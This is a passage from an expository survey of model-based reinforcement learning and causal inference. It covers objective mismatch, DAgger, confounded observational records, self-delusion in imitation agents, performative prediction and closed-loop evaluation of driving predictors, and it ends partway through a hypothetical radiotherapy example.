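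Suppose a region makes up 1% of the data, but the new policy spends 30% of its time there. An average error of 0.01 on the data could come entirely from that region, where the error would be 1. The average error on the policy's own actions would be at least 0.3, thirty times the average error on the data. Ross and Bagnell consider such cases likely in practice, because a model with little data on a region may badly underestimate the costs there, and the planner will then send the agent to that region.

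The upper limit on Batch's regret depends on how poorly the exploration distribution matches both the learned policy and the policy it is compared with. Because nobody knows the learned policy in advance, the safest exploration distribution is often uniform over all situations and actions. The mismatch factor then grows with the number of situations and actions, and the regret may grow too.

The alternative, DAgger (short for Dataset Aggregation), works in rounds. In each round, half of the new data come from running the current policy and half from the exploration distribution. The agent then refits its model to all the data collected so far and plans again. This means the current policy visits any state-action pair at most twice as often as that pair appears in the round's data, so the limit no longer includes the mismatch for the learned policy.

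The mismatch for the rival policy remains, so the exploration data must still cover the states that good policies visit. An expert's demonstrations can provide this coverage. Ross and Bagnell require an even split between exploration data and the agent's own data because the agent's data could otherwise far outnumber the exploration data, and the fitted model might then fail to account for what an expert would do. DAgger fails to find a good policy only if no model of the chosen type fits the combined data well, whereas Batch can fail even when its model fits its training data well. DAgger's guarantee covers the best policy from all the rounds, or a random mixture of those policies, but not necessarily the last one.

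Ross and Bagnell tested DAgger and Batch on a simulated helicopter, with three exploration distributions: an expert controller, the same controller with noise in its commands, and small random deviations from the desired path. When the helicopter had to hover, DAgger eventually performed well with all three distributions, while Batch did so with only one. DAgger also ended up better than the expert. A related method that used expert data only in its first round improved at first and then levelled off, which they attribute to the lack of further exploration data. On a harder manoeuvre, in which the helicopter circles with its nose pointing inwards, DAgger did better than Batch with every distribution.

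Control engineers had already found an advantage in fitting models to data recorded while a feedback controller runs the system, which they call closed-loop identification. In open-loop identification, the inputs do not depend on the system's responses. In *Identification for control*, Hjalmarsson, Gevers and colleagues (1994) compared the two for three design aims: minimising the variance of the output, balancing deviations against control effort, and making the system imitate a reference model. Closed-loop identification gave better controllers for all three. In *For Model-based Control Design, Closed-loop Identification Gives Better Performance*, Hjalmarsson, Gevers and De Bruyne (1996) developed the result further.

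Hjalmarsson and colleagues assumed that the true system is among the models the engineers could fit, so the only errors come from noise in a limited amount of data. They showed that closed-loop data can help even then, because a finite experiment still leaves some parts of the model more precise than others. Earlier arguments for closed-loop data had mostly concerned models too simple to be accurate everywhere, which needed to be accurate at least where the controller operates. Ross and Bagnell's guarantees cover the case in which no available model is exactly right.

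### Thousands of models compared

In *Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, Lambert, Amos and colleagues (2020) measured how closely prediction and performance are correlated across many models. They introduced the term "objective mismatch" for training a model to predict well and then using it to earn reward, in the hope that better prediction will lead to more reward. Earlier work had proposed remedies, but in their view none had examined the problem in detail.

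Lambert and colleagues collected 1,000 models of cart-pole, a task in which a cart has to balance a pole, and 2,400 models of half-cheetah, a simulated two-legged runner. All the models came from PETS, a method that plans with neural-network models. For each model, the researchers compared the average reward over ten trials with the model's likelihood, a measure of the probability it assigned to the transitions that actually occurred. They calculated the likelihood on three kinds of data: successful expert runs, runs of PETS itself, and samples from the whole range of situations and actions.

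On the expert data, models with higher likelihood tended to earn more reward. The trend weakened as the data covered more of the possible situations, and there was no clear trend on samples from the whole range. This fits the value-difference identity, in which errors matter only in situations the policy reaches. It also shows that logged data from a good policy can be a better test of a model than broad random data. Even on the expert data the relationship was loose, and for half-cheetah the rewards fell into two clusters because some early trials had ended in a failure the runner could not recover from.

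The mismatch also appeared during training. For cart-pole models trained on a grid of all situations, reward peaked well before validation error reached its lowest point. The error was still slowly improving after 500 passes through the data, when reward had already begun to fall. Error on the PETS runs started to rise before the reward fell, which Lambert and colleagues found encouraging because someone might notice the rise and stop training in time.

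Another experiment tested whether a model could be made worse for planning without lowering its likelihood on validation data. It started with a cart-pole model that gave the planner a reward of 176, and searched for changes to the model's last layer, about 1% of its parameters, that would lower the reward. The search heavily penalised any drop in validation likelihood. With the altered model, the reward fell to 98, although the likelihood was slightly higher than before. The actions planned along an expert run were much like those planned with the original model, apart from one spike. The experiment proves that likelihood can't guarantee performance. It gives little evidence of how often ordinary training produces such a model, because the search was designed to find one.

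Lambert and colleagues also gave training data more weight the closer they were to the best path. This helped with small datasets, but models trained on data too close to that path did worse because they predicted poorly when the agent strayed from it. Ross and Bagnell's exploration data address the same weakness.

Wei and colleagues caution against overinterpreting the mismatch. They cite work in which performance improved less and less as accuracy increased, and note that poor results often have a simpler cause: the model has not captured the environment well enough, and the policy exploits its errors.

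### A collapse that stored data did not predict

In *Reward Observability and the Limits of Offline Checkpoint Selection*, Smolyanskiy and Shock (2026) looked for a way to tell from stored data when a model would stop being useful for planning. Their task was LunarLander, a simple simulation in which a craft must land gently on a pad. They trained world models on 872 episodes flown by two people, including clean landings, near misses and crashes. They saved 100 versions of a model during training and tested each in 20 episodes. The planner used model predictive control, comparing hundreds of 25-step action sequences at every step.

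In the main training run, the average return (total reward per episode, smoothed over neighbouring versions) climbed to +153 and then collapsed, while the loss on held-out human flights kept improving throughout. Five of eight runs with identical code and different random seeds collapsed. One seed collapsed to a final return of −31.9 on one type of graphics processor but reached +157.6 on another. Among three runs that kept most of their performance, final return rose with validation loss, from +124.1 at a loss of 32.75 to +157.6 at 34.68 and +189.1 at 35.98. The run with the lowest loss also had a more restricted reward predictor, so the three are not a clean comparison.

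Smolyanskiy and Shock then screened 27 offline measures, each summarised in four ways, giving 108 candidate predictors for 17 runs. With so many candidates and so few runs, some will correlate strongly with the outcome by chance, so they compared the candidates with the best correlation found after shuffling the outcomes. None of the 108 passed this test. The most promising candidate had an absolute correlation of 0.82, but its correlations on 12 new runs were only −0.17 and −0.09.

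They also withdrew a claim from earlier versions of the paper that a measure called the Reward Observability Fraction predicted performance and could pick out good models without a test flight. This fraction describes how much of what the reward predictor responds to would show up in the next observations. The claim rested on a correlation of −0.71 in a single training run, but in further runs the correlation ranged from −0.55 to +0.79.

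The best of many measures or models looks better than it is when it is chosen, just as the best of many actions does. *Optimizer's Information Criterion* (2023) describes the general problem, closely related to overfitting, that a decision tuned to perform well on some data will look better on those data than it really is. Smolyanskiy and Shock measured this directly. They chose one policy trained inside the world model and one trained without it, each the best of 20 candidates on the same 100 episodes. On 100 new episodes, the average return fell from 217 to 190 for the policy trained inside the model and from 193 to 184 for the other.

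The cause of the collapse remains unknown. The distance between the planner's imagined observations and the training data stayed flat in every run tested, which suggests that the planner was not leaving the region covered by the human flights. However, this test began before the craft touched the ground and did not cover the landing. Prediction errors during actual flights did not distinguish the runs either, because errors near the ground grew in both healthy and collapsing runs. These measurements were noisy, with only ten episodes per version. On a second task, moving a simulated arm, no run collapsed across eight seeds. Smolyanskiy and Shock conclude that the practical answer is a small amount of closed-loop testing.

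### When the model also has to predict rewards

The value-difference identity assumes that the rewards are known. Many agents use a reward model instead, which predicts the reward for a situation and action. If r̂ is the predicted reward and r the true one, the same derivation gives

$$V_{\text{model}}(\pi) - V_{\text{true}}(\pi) = \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\;\mathbb{E}_{(s,a) \sim d_\pi}\left[\hat r(s,a) - r(s,a) + \gamma\, G(s,a)\right]$$

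Errors in predicting rewards, like errors in predicting the next situation, matter in the situations the policy reaches. A planner will likewise seek out actions whose rewards the model overestimates.

A low training error doesn't guarantee low regret. Suppose the best action is worth 1, and another action, worth 0, makes up 0.1% of the training data. A reward model predicts 2 for the rare action and is right about all the others. Its average absolute error on the data is only 0.002, but the planner takes the rare action and gets 0 instead of 1, a regret of 1. If the action were ten times rarer, the training error would fall to 0.0002 and the regret would still be 1. More data of the same kind would help only if it included the rare action often enough to correct the model's prediction.

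Crashes in LunarLander are one such rare event. A crash brings a reward of −100, but it can only happen on the last step of an episode, and last steps make up less than 0.5% of the human flight data. When the model had received the observation of a crash, its reward predictor gave about −80. When the model had to predict the same crash 25 steps ahead, the reward predictor gave only −7 to −10. The planner therefore relied mainly on the small rewards for approaching the pad slowly and upright. All eight runs tested for this error had it, but changes in the error did not track which runs lost performance.

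## Why records of other agents' choices can mislead an agent that acts

The LunarLander crashes were hard to predict partly because the data contained so few of them. But records of other agents' choices can mislead even with unlimited examples of every action. If the people who chose the recorded actions used information that the records leave out, a model that fits the records exactly can still be wrong about what will happen when an agent acts.

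### Seeing an action and performing it

In an invented example, a hospital records which patients received a treatment and which survived, but not how ill they were. Half the patients are severely ill and half are mildly ill.

| | Severe | Mild |
|---|---|---|
| Survival without treatment | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Survival with treatment | 0.7 | 0.95 |
| Share of patients the doctors treated | 90% | 10% |

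The treatment helps both groups. But 90% of the treated patients are severe, so survival among the treated is 0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.95 = 0.725. Only 10% of the untreated patients are severe, so survival among the untreated is 0.1 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.86. A model that predicts these two numbers is perfectly accurate on the logged data, and a planner using it will withhold the treatment from everyone. Survival will then be 0.70, although treating everyone would achieve 0.825. The doctors achieved about 0.79, so the agent does worse than the people whose records trained its model.

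Severity is a confounder in this example: a factor that influences both which action someone took and what followed, and that the model does not see. Judea Pearl, a computer scientist who developed much of the modern theory of causation, uses two notations to keep the resulting quantities apart. P(y | a) is the probability of outcome y among the cases in which someone took action a. P(y | do(a)) is the probability of y if an agent sets the action to a from outside. As *Generalization of Pearl's Front-Door Criterion* (2026) explains, setting the action this way removes all influence of its usual causes. With s for severity, the two probabilities are

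$$P(y \mid a) = \sum_s P(y \mid a, s)\,P(s \mid a) \qquad\qquad P(y \mid do(a)) = \sum_s P(y \mid a, s)\,P(s)$$

The two expressions differ only in the last factor. In the records, treatment is evidence of severity because the doctors mostly treated severe cases. If an agent treats everyone, its decision to treat is not evidence of severity, and only half of its patients are severe cases. A planner therefore needs P(y | do(a)), but a model trained to predict the records learns P(y | a).

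A random-action test, known in medicine as a randomised trial, would expose both of the model's errors. If a coin flip decided who received the treatment, severity would no longer be linked to treatment, and the survival rates would be 0.825 and 0.70.

Records can also make a harmful action look good. *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2020) describes a hypothetical drug whose recipients have a survival rate 43 percentage points higher than that of other patients. Yet survival would be 25% if everyone took the drug and 40% if no one did. Recipients do better in the records because the doctors are good at choosing who should get the drug. Of the untreated patients who survived, about 90% would have died if they had taken it.

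### When acting exposes the error

The agent in the hospital example soon gets evidence that its model is wrong. It stops treating patients, expects a survival rate of 0.86 and observes 0.70. If it replaces the old estimate with the new one, treatment has the higher predicted survival rate, at 0.725. The agent then treats everyone, observes a rate of 0.825 and continues. It has found the better action without deliberate exploration and without learning that severity exists.

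The switch takes much longer if the agent pools its own results with the old records. The pooled estimate for untreated patients falls below 0.725 only when more than 84% of those patients are the agent's own cases. If the records contain 5,000 untreated patients, the agent will leave about 27,000 more untreated before it switches.

With slightly different numbers, acting would never expose the error. Suppose treatment raised the survival rate of severe patients only to 0.6. The survival rate of treated patients in the records would then be 0.635, although treating everyone would achieve 0.775. The agent would again stop treating and observe 0.70, which is better than 0.635, so it would have no reason to switch. From then on its own-action error would be zero, while its regret would be 0.075 per patient. The agent would be stuck like the bacterium that only tumbled, but its false prediction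 would come from accurate records rather than a bad start.

### What observational records can settle

No analysis of the hospital's records alone could have ruled out this mistake. Bareinboim and colleagues sort questions about a system into three levels, roughly seeing, doing and imagining. Doing covers the effects of actions, and imagining covers what would have happened if someone had acted differently. Their Causal Hierarchy Theorem shows that, for almost every system, even complete knowledge at one level is not enough to answer every question at the next. A system drawn at random from any smooth distribution has zero probability of being an exception. There are no exceptions between seeing and doing, because for every system there is another that would produce the same observational records but respond differently to some action.

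Bareinboim and colleagues give a small example of two such systems. In one, a coin flip decides whether a patient receives a treatment, and a second, independent flip decides whether the patient survives, so the treatment does nothing. In the other, the treatment would save a quarter of all patients, but those patients never receive it, and it makes no difference to the rest. In both systems, half of the patients receive the treatment, and half of each group survive. Treating everyone would leave survival at 50% in the first system but raise it to 75% in the second.

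*The Causal Description Gap* (2026) measures how much information about interventions can be missing from observational data. It constructs systems of n variables in which a description of fixed length is enough to answer every observational question, but answering the questions about interventions takes a number of bits that grows with n². These are worst cases, so they show that training on observations can fail to teach a model the effects of actions, but not how often it fails.

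Bareinboim and colleagues stress that their theorem still allows learning about causes from observational data, but the analyst also needs assumptions about how the data arose. If the hospital had recorded severity, and severity were the only confounder, the formula for P(y | do(a)) would give the right answers from the records alone: 0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.95 = 0.825 with treatment and 0.70 without. *Directed information and Pearl's causal calculus* (2011) gives a general sufficient condition, which is to observe the action, the outcome and all the direct causes of the action. Sometimes less is enough. For example, Pearl's front-door criterion can work with an unrecorded confounder if the action affects the outcome only through a recorded intermediate step and certain other conditions hold.

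The records must also contain each action in each kind of situation. The hospital's doctors treated 10% of mild patients, which is enough to estimate how they respond to treatment. If the doctors had treated none, the records would contain no data for estimating the 0.95 in the formula. Methods that reweight logged data have the same requirement.

An analyst usually can't confirm from the records that they include every cause of an action. Doctors, for example, may notice things about a patient that they never write down. Confirming this is easier when a program chose the actions and stored all its inputs, since those inputs are the direct causes.

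### Records with almost one action per situation

Skilled experts tend to do the same thing whenever they are in the same situation, which causes trouble even when nothing is hidden. Suppose an expert always takes the action π_E(s) in situation s, and T(s, a) is the true next situation. Then the predictor

$$M(s,a) = T(s, \pi_E(s))$$

ignores the action a, like the constant forecast in the run-or-tumble example, but has no error at all on the expert's runs. *AnyGoal* uses this construction to show that accuracy on expert runs cannot distinguish a model of what actions do from a model of what experts usually bring about.

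To test how much this matters, *AnyGoal* trained world models on expert runs of four simulated tasks and then gave them eight new tasks in the same environments. The training data contained the individual positions and movements in the new tasks, but rarely in the same combinations. In Push-T, for example, the expert pushes a T-shaped block into a marked position, so it nearly always moves towards the block when far from it. In the new task Avoid-T, the agent has to reach a corner without touching the block. In Stack-T, also new, it has to push the block into a cross-shaped arrangement with the target. In the peg tasks, the expert inserts a peg into a slot, and the new task is to pull one out.

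The table gives the percentage of planning runs that reached their goal. The first four models work from images, while the last receives the true positions and angles.

| Task | LeWorldModel | Sensorimotor World Model | DINO-WM | DriftWorld | Model given true state |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push-T (training task) | 84.7 | 84.7 | 74.0 | 43.3 | 92.7 |
| Avoid-T | 27.3 | 85.3 | 11.3 | 0 | 100 |
| Stack-T | 46.0 | 32.0 | 40.7 | 19.3 | 70.7 |
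| Insert peg (training task) | 26.7 | 70.0 | 35.3 | 63.3 | 74.0 |
| Extract peg | 6.0 | 24.0 | 11.3 | 18.7 | 16.7 |

Three of the four image-based models did badly on Avoid-T, which only requires moving through empty space. The model with access to the true state succeeded every time, so expert data were enough to learn how the agent moves. Those three image-based models probably had trouble interpreting unfamiliar scenes. The Sensorimotor World Model, which also learns to infer the action from two successive observations, did as well on Avoid-T as on its training task.

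Tasks that involve contact with an object were difficult even with the true state. On Stack-T, the one-step prediction error of the model in the last column was 476 times its error on Push-T. The ratio is large partly because its Push-T error was tiny, and the model still succeeded in 70.7% of runs. On one navigation task, DriftWorld's error fell to 1% of its level on the training task, but its success rate also fell, from 90% to 73.3%.

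*AnyGoal* also tested directly whether LeWorldModel responds to the action it receives. The researchers kept the situation the same, replaced the recorded action with each of a fixed set of alternatives, and measured how much the model's internal representations changed. The representations changed less in regions where the expert's goal strongly constrained its behaviour. One would expect this if the model partly ignored the action there, but low sensitivity alone doesn't prove that its predictions are wrong.

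A model does not need to see every combination of situation and action to predict well. If a robot hand is moving freely, its next position may depend on its current position and the motor command, but not on where a block is lying. A new arrangement of hand and block is then a combination of familiar cases. *AnyGoal* proves that such transfer works if the model has correctly learned each local rule, such as how the free hand moves, and the new task uses each rule only within the range of its training data. When the hand touches the block, more variables affect one another, so familiar cases are harder to reuse.

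### Models that treat their own actions as evidence

Many agents learn to imitate rather than to predict the results of actions. A sequence model, such as a language model, learns to predict the next item in a record of someone's actions and observations. A developer turns it into an agent by letting it generate the actions itself. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) shows that a confounder can mislead this kind of agent too.

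In the simplest example from Ortega and colleagues, one of two boxes contains a prize and the other a frog. An expert who knows where the prize is always opens the right box. A model trained on the expert's choices, but not on the prize's location, correctly predicts that the expert will find the prize. If the model has to choose, it picks a box at random, because the expert opened each box equally often. It then predicts with certainty that the box contains the prize, when the true probability is one half. Ortega and colleagues call this error a self-delusion.

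The mistake comes from how the model updates its probabilities for the hidden fact θ, here the location of the prize. After an action a and an observation o, the two possible updates are

$$P(\theta \mid a, o) \propto P(\theta)\,P(a \mid \theta)\,P(o \mid \theta, a) \qquad\qquad P(\theta \mid do(a), o) \propto P(\theta)\,P(o \mid \theta, a)$$

The first formula is right for the expert's actions because the expert's choice depends on θ. For the model's own actions, the correct formula is the second, which leaves out the factor P(a | θ). An agent can learn about the world from the effects of its actions, but the fact that it chose them is not evidence about facts it could not see.

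Over many steps, the mistake can reinforce itself. Ortega and colleagues had a model imitate an expert who usually pulled the best arm of a slot machine with several arms. When the model treated its own pulls as evidence of what the expert knew, it settled on the wrong arm in two of three runs. In one of those, it pulled arm 3 in 19 of 20 rounds, although it won only five times and arm 1 was the best. When it used the second update, all three runs ended on arm 1. The three runs only illustrate the mathematical argument, which doesn't depend on them.

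*Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues, 2024) describes a language model that is asked about a research paper whose author it can't identify. The model guesses "Maxwell", and the guess becomes part of the text from which it predicts the next words. In its training data, people who named an author usually knew who it was, so the model continues as if Maxwell were the author.

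As a remedy, Ortega and colleagues propose that the agent choose its own action during training and that an expert then reveal the right one. Stored demonstrations can't replace the expert, even if they contain every possible sequence. If the agent opens a different box from the one in the record, the record doesn't show what would have happened next. Another record that begins with the agent's choice doesn't help either, because the prize may have been somewhere else when that record was made. The problem is negligible, however, when the observations reveal most of what the expert knew.

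### When a model misjudges its own next moves

The hidden fact can also be the identity of the player. Douglas and colleagues illustrate this with a three-round game in which the player chooses a diamond or a heart each round. The best strategy is to play three diamonds, which always wins. Starting with a heart wins half the time, whatever follows, and every other sequence loses.

Suppose a model learns from players who choose at random. Those who start with a diamond win only a quarter of the time, because they seldom go on to play two more. Of the winners, one third started with a diamond and two thirds with a heart. A common way to turn such a model into an agent is to have it choose actions as a winner would. This agent starts with a diamond one third of the time, and from there it plays perfectly, since every winner who started with a diamond played two more. It therefore wins 1/3 ×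 1 + 2/3 × 1/2 = 2/3 of its games, though it could win them all by always starting with a diamond.

Douglas and colleagues call this predictor-policy incoherence. The agent avoids the diamond because the players in its training data tended to waste that opening, although the agent never would. More data from the same players would not help. *Incoherence in Goal-Conditioned Autoregressive Models* (2025) likewise describes it as a structural problem that better predictions do not fix.

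Fine-tuning, which means training the model further, fixes this if the new data come from the agent's own games. In those games, the agent wins whenever it starts with a diamond. Half of its wins now start with a diamond, so the retrained agent chooses a diamond half the time. Further rounds of retraining raise the share to 2/3, 4/5 and so on towards 1. Douglas and colleagues prove that repeated retraining leads to an optimal policy in any game with finitely many situations and actions, a fixed length and a win-or-lose result, provided that the original players sometimes took every action in every situation.

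Retraining on the agent's own runs also removes self-delusion, because the actions in those runs no longer depend on anything hidden from the agent. Douglas and colleagues tested this with a padlock that had a 15-digit binary code, whose last five digits changed from game to game. The model learned from experts who knew the whole code, so it was far too confident that its own attempts would open the lock. Retraining made its forecasts much more accurate, reducing the researchers' measure of this delusion from 1.39 to 0.18, but the success rate only rose from 16.3% to 17.1% because the agent still didn't know the code.

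In tic-tac-toe against a random opponent, two rounds of retraining raised the model's average score when moving first from 0.71 to 0.83, with a win counting as 1 and a draw as ½. Measured incoherence fell from 4.48 to 4.05, then rose to 4.63. In theory, incoherence is only guaranteed to disappear in the long run, so this experiment shows that retraining improved the agent's play, but not that reduced incoherence was the reason.

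Neither experiment used a full-scale language model, but later work has found a related effect in such models. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) had language models look up numbers and keep a running total, a long task that required no planning. According to *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026), accuracy per step declined, and errors in a model's history caused further errors, regardless of the model's size. One possible cause is that a model trained on human text continues a record full of mistakes as a careless author would, but the experiment did not establish this.

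Prompting the models to check their own work did not fully remove the effect. Showing a model only its most recent steps helped considerably, but this works only when earlier steps don't matter. The effect disappeared when models reasoned in writing before answering. Developers usually train such reasoning with reinforcement learning on a model's own outputs, which would fit Douglas and colleagues' explanation. But the reasoning could also have helped in other ways.

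### Learning from records how to experiment

Records can also teach an agent how to find out what it needs to know. In *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models*, Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained agents purely by imitation on the runs of an expert experimenter. Each run involved five variables, whose influences on one another differed between runs. The expert first set each variable in turn and observed how the others changed. It then used the results to choose the best way to raise a particular variable.

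D never influenced E in the training data, even indirectly, but in the test it was the strongest influence on E or lay on the path from the strongest influence. The agents discovered this through their own experiments and achieved nearly the best possible reward. Their choices matched the optimal strategy significantly more often than they matched simpler rules, such as repeating whichever action had produced the highest value. In a version with ten variables, of which only five mattered in each run, the agents also learned to experiment on just those five, including in combinations absent from the training data.

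These results are compatible with the Causal Hierarchy Theorem, because the training data included interventions and the agents could intervene during the test. In follow-up experiments, Lampinen and colleagues found that observing without intervening was not enough. They argue that data from interventions are still interventional when a learner receives them passively, just as experimental results are still experimental for someone who reads about them in a paper. Language models learn from many reports of experiments.

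The expert in the five-variable task also based its choices on experiments that appeared in the record, so its actions didn't reveal any private knowledge, unlike those of the expert who knew where the prize was. This probably helps explain why imitation worked here.

When the data do leave the cause open, explanations in words can help. In another task, the rewarded object had a unique colour, shape and texture, so the rewards alone did not show which feature mattered. Agents that also learned to predict explanations mentioning shape later chose objects by shape, and the same method worked for colour and texture. Lampinen and colleagues also gave a 70-billion-parameter language model four worked examples in which one of the three features was never relevant. The model could then identify that feature as the relevant one through experiments, but only if the examples included explanations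 or written reasoning.

The causal systems in these experiments were small and had no feedback loops, and the agents had only a few experiments to choose from. Lampinen and colleagues expect agents trained further on their own actions to develop more robust strategies than agents trained only on records.

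## When acting on a prediction changes the outcome

Retraining a model on an agent's own actions removes errors that came from other people's choices, but the retrained model can change the outcomes again once it is in use. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, give an example of a self-negating prediction and a self-fulfilling one. If a navigation service predicts light traffic on a route, drivers switch to it and the traffic gets heavier. If a video site predicts that a visitor will like a video, it displays the video prominently, which makes the visitor more likely to watch it.

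The forecasts in this section leave out the agent's action, so acting on one can change whether it comes true. For example, if a doctor reads a forecast of whether a patient will be alive in six months and then chooses the treatment, the outcome depends on that choice. A forecast that takes the action as input doesn't become false merely because the agent acts on it.

### Models that change their own test data

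Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, call a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it is meant to predict. They write D(θ) for the distribution of cases and outcomes that results when a model with parameters θ is in use. The model's error on the data it brings about is its performative risk:

$$PR(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{z \sim D(\theta)}\left[\text{loss}(z;\theta)\right]$$

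Here θ appears twice, because changing the model changes both the forecasts and the data. This leads to two different ideas of a best model:

$$\theta_{\text{stable}} = \arg\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{z \sim D(\theta_{\text{stable}})}\left[\text{loss}(z;\theta)\right] \qquad\qquad \theta_{\text{optimal}} = \arg\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{z \sim D(\theta)}\left[\text{loss}(z;\theta)\right]$$

A performatively stable model is the best fit to the data that result from deploying it, so retraining on those data leaves it unchanged. A performatively optimal model has the lowest loss of all models when each is evaluated on the data that result from its own deployment.

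Perdomo and colleagues illustrate the difference with a biased coin, and the same mathematics applies to the video site. Suppose half the visitors are fans of a genre. The model predicts that fans will watch a video with probability 0.5 + θ and other visitors with probability 0.5 − θ. Because the site promotes what it expects people to watch, the true probabilities also depend on θ. They are 0.7 + 0.2θ for fans and 0.3 − 0.2θ for others.

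The site starts with a forecast of 50% for everyone, and 70% of fans watch. A model fitted to these logs predicts 70%, but when the site uses it, 74% of fans watch. Retraining raises the forecast to 74% and the outcome to 74.8%. With further retraining, both converge to 75%, the stable model's forecast. The optimal model has θ = 1/3.

| | Stable model | Optimal model |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast for fans | 75% | 83.3% |
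| Fans who watch | 75% | 76.7% |
| Squared error against true probabilities | 0 | 0.0044 |
| Squared error on actual outcomes | 0.1875 | 0.1833 |

The optimal model's forecasts are exaggerated, so they are slightly wrong, but they push people towards behaviour that is easier to predict, which reduces the error by more than the exaggeration adds. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call this steering, as opposed to learning, which means fitting the data as they stand. On the stable model's data, the exaggerated forecasts would have an error of 0.1944, worse than the stable model's 0.1875, so they do better only because they change the data. Neither error depends on whether visitors benefit from watching.

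The site can easily check stability by collecting data with the current model, fitting a new one and seeing whether it does any better on those data. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable models to echo chambers, because the data they produce never give a reason to change them. Optimality is harder to establish, because data collected under one model generally don't show how another would perform once in use. Perdomo and colleagues prove that repeated retraining leads to a stable model if the loss function is smooth and sufficiently curved and changes in the model affect the data only weakly. If any of these conditions fails, retraining may never reach a stable model.

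### Prediction error before and during the drive

Self-driving cars often use one program to predict where nearby road users will go and another to plan the car's own movements. If a forecast makes the car brake, the driver behind may brake too, so the forecast has changed the traffic. Recorded data can't capture this, because the people in it were reacting to what the recorded car did. *What Truly Matters in Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Driving?* (Tran, Wu and colleagues, 2023) is probably the clearest direct comparison of prediction error on recorded data with prediction error during driving.

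The eight predictors ranged from a rule that everyone keeps moving at the same velocity to neural networks that use maps and interactions between road users. Their training data came from the same traffic simulator as the driving tests, so differences between simulated and real traffic can't explain the results. Two planners used the forecasts to control the car's speed. RVO, the simpler one, plans a short time ahead and treats the forecasts as certain, while DESPOT allows for uncertainty and for other road users' reactions. Each predictor ran in 50 scenarios with each planner.

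Tran and colleagues measured prediction error as the average distance between predicted and actual positions. They call it static error when measured on the recorded dataset and dynamic error when measured while the car uses the predictor's output to drive. Their driving score combines safety, speed and smoothness. The safety part depends on how often another road user came within a metre of the car.

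Static error had no significant correlation with the driving score. With DESPOT, larger static errors went with better driving, though this may have been chance. Dynamic error tracked driving performance much better. Replacing static with dynamic error shifted the correlation by 0.77 out of a possible 1.00 for RVO and by 1.16 out of a possible 1.65 for DESPOT. The possible shift appears to be the distance to a perfect correlation of −1, where lower error always means better driving. If so, the correlation went from about 0 to −0.77 for RVO and from +0.65 to −0.51 for DESPOT.

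Tran and colleagues conclude that static error misleads mainly because the car's behaviour changes the traffic. The evidence is good for RVO but weaker for DESPOT, because with only eight predictors a correlation at least as strong as −0.51 would arise by chance about one time in five. Dynamic error and the driving score also come from the same drives, so difficult traffic could worsen both. The 0.77 shift can't be attributed to this cause alone, because giving predictors credit for the best of several predicted paths also shifted the RVO correlation, by 0.70, and the two shifts add up to more than the total.

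Computing speed had a separate effect. In the tests above, the simulator paused until the planner had made a fixed number of predictions. Tran and colleagues then ran DESPOT with limited time, first in real time and later with the simulation slowed down.

| Predictor | Time per prediction | Driving score in real time | Driving score with 30 times as long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant velocity | 0.001 s | 0.753 | 0.761 |
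| Constant acceleration | 0.001 s | 0.739 | 0.779 |
| LSTM (a neural network) | 0.010 s | 0.644 | 0.766 |
| HiVT (a neural network) | 0.024 s | 0.616 | 0.753 |
| Nearest neighbour | 0.224 s | 0.526 | 0.692 |

In real time, the two simplest rules did best because they left the planner more time to search. With more time, the LSTM overtook constant velocity. Dynamic error was also less closely related to driving performance when time was short, so even error measured on the car's own drives doesn't fully capture how useful a predictor is to the planner.

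Later research also finds that distance error on recorded data poorly predicts how well a car drives, but it is less clear what measure should replace it. *Closing the Loop* (Bouzidi, Schlauch and colleagues, 2025) tested newer predictors in 50 scenes where the car had to interact with other road users. Neither error on datasets nor error during the simulation reliably tracked how well the car drove. One planner, which uses only the most probable forecast, scored 0.697 with simple motion rules whose error was above 1.5 metres, but only 0.654 with the neural network that had the lowest error in the simulation (0.87 metres). A second planner, which prepares for several possible futures, did worst with the simple rules.

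Other traffic in these scenes replayed its recorded movements whatever the car did. The simulation therefore left out the reactions that Tran and colleagues consider most important, so the two studies don't directly conflict on that point. They do differ on consistency over time. Bouzidi and colleagues found that the first planner did worse when forecasts changed erratically from one moment to the next, while Tran and colleagues found only a weak relationship. The planner itself can also limit performance. Even with perfect forecasts, the first planner had collisions in 12% of scenes and the second in 2%.

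Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?*, compared published results for complete driving systems. Distance from the recorded human route had no significant correlation with closed-loop driving performance (−0.36 across seven systems). A newer open-loop score, which checks whether a planned route avoids collisions, makes progress and stays on the road, had a rank correlation of 0.90 with closed-loop performance across eight systems. This suggests that a test on recorded data can be useful if it scores a plan's consequences rather than its similarity to what a human did.

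The newer score is still misleading in some cases. SafeDrive had the best safety results on recorded data but came only fifth of eight in closed-loop driving, apparently because it was too cautious and lost points for driving slowly. Wang and colleagues cite Waymo research that found open-loop error predicted closed-loop failures within one family of models but not across families. According to *LaWanle* (2026), open-loop gains did not reliably carry over to closed-loop driving on a benchmark of 28 kinds of safety-critical events. The best of 20 learned driving policies succeeded in 62% of cases there, compared with 81% for a planner with hand-written rules.

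### A harmful forecast that comes true

In medicine, a model can look more accurate after deployment because its use has harmed patients. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical cancer centre that gives radiotherapy to all its patients with end-stage disease. The treatment has side effects, so the centre decides to reserve it for those with the longest expected survival. It builds a model that predicts six-month survival from tumour growth rate. Patients with fast-growing tumours die sooner, but their tumours are the ones that respond to radiotherapy.

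The following figures are invented to fit this case. Half the patients have fast-growing tumours.

| | Fast-growing tumour | Slow-growing tumour | All patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survival when everyone gets radiotherapy | 40% | 60% | 50% |
| Model's forecast | 40% | 60% | 50% |
| Treatment once the centre uses the model | none | radiotherapy | |
| Survival once the centre uses the model | 20% | 60% | 40% |

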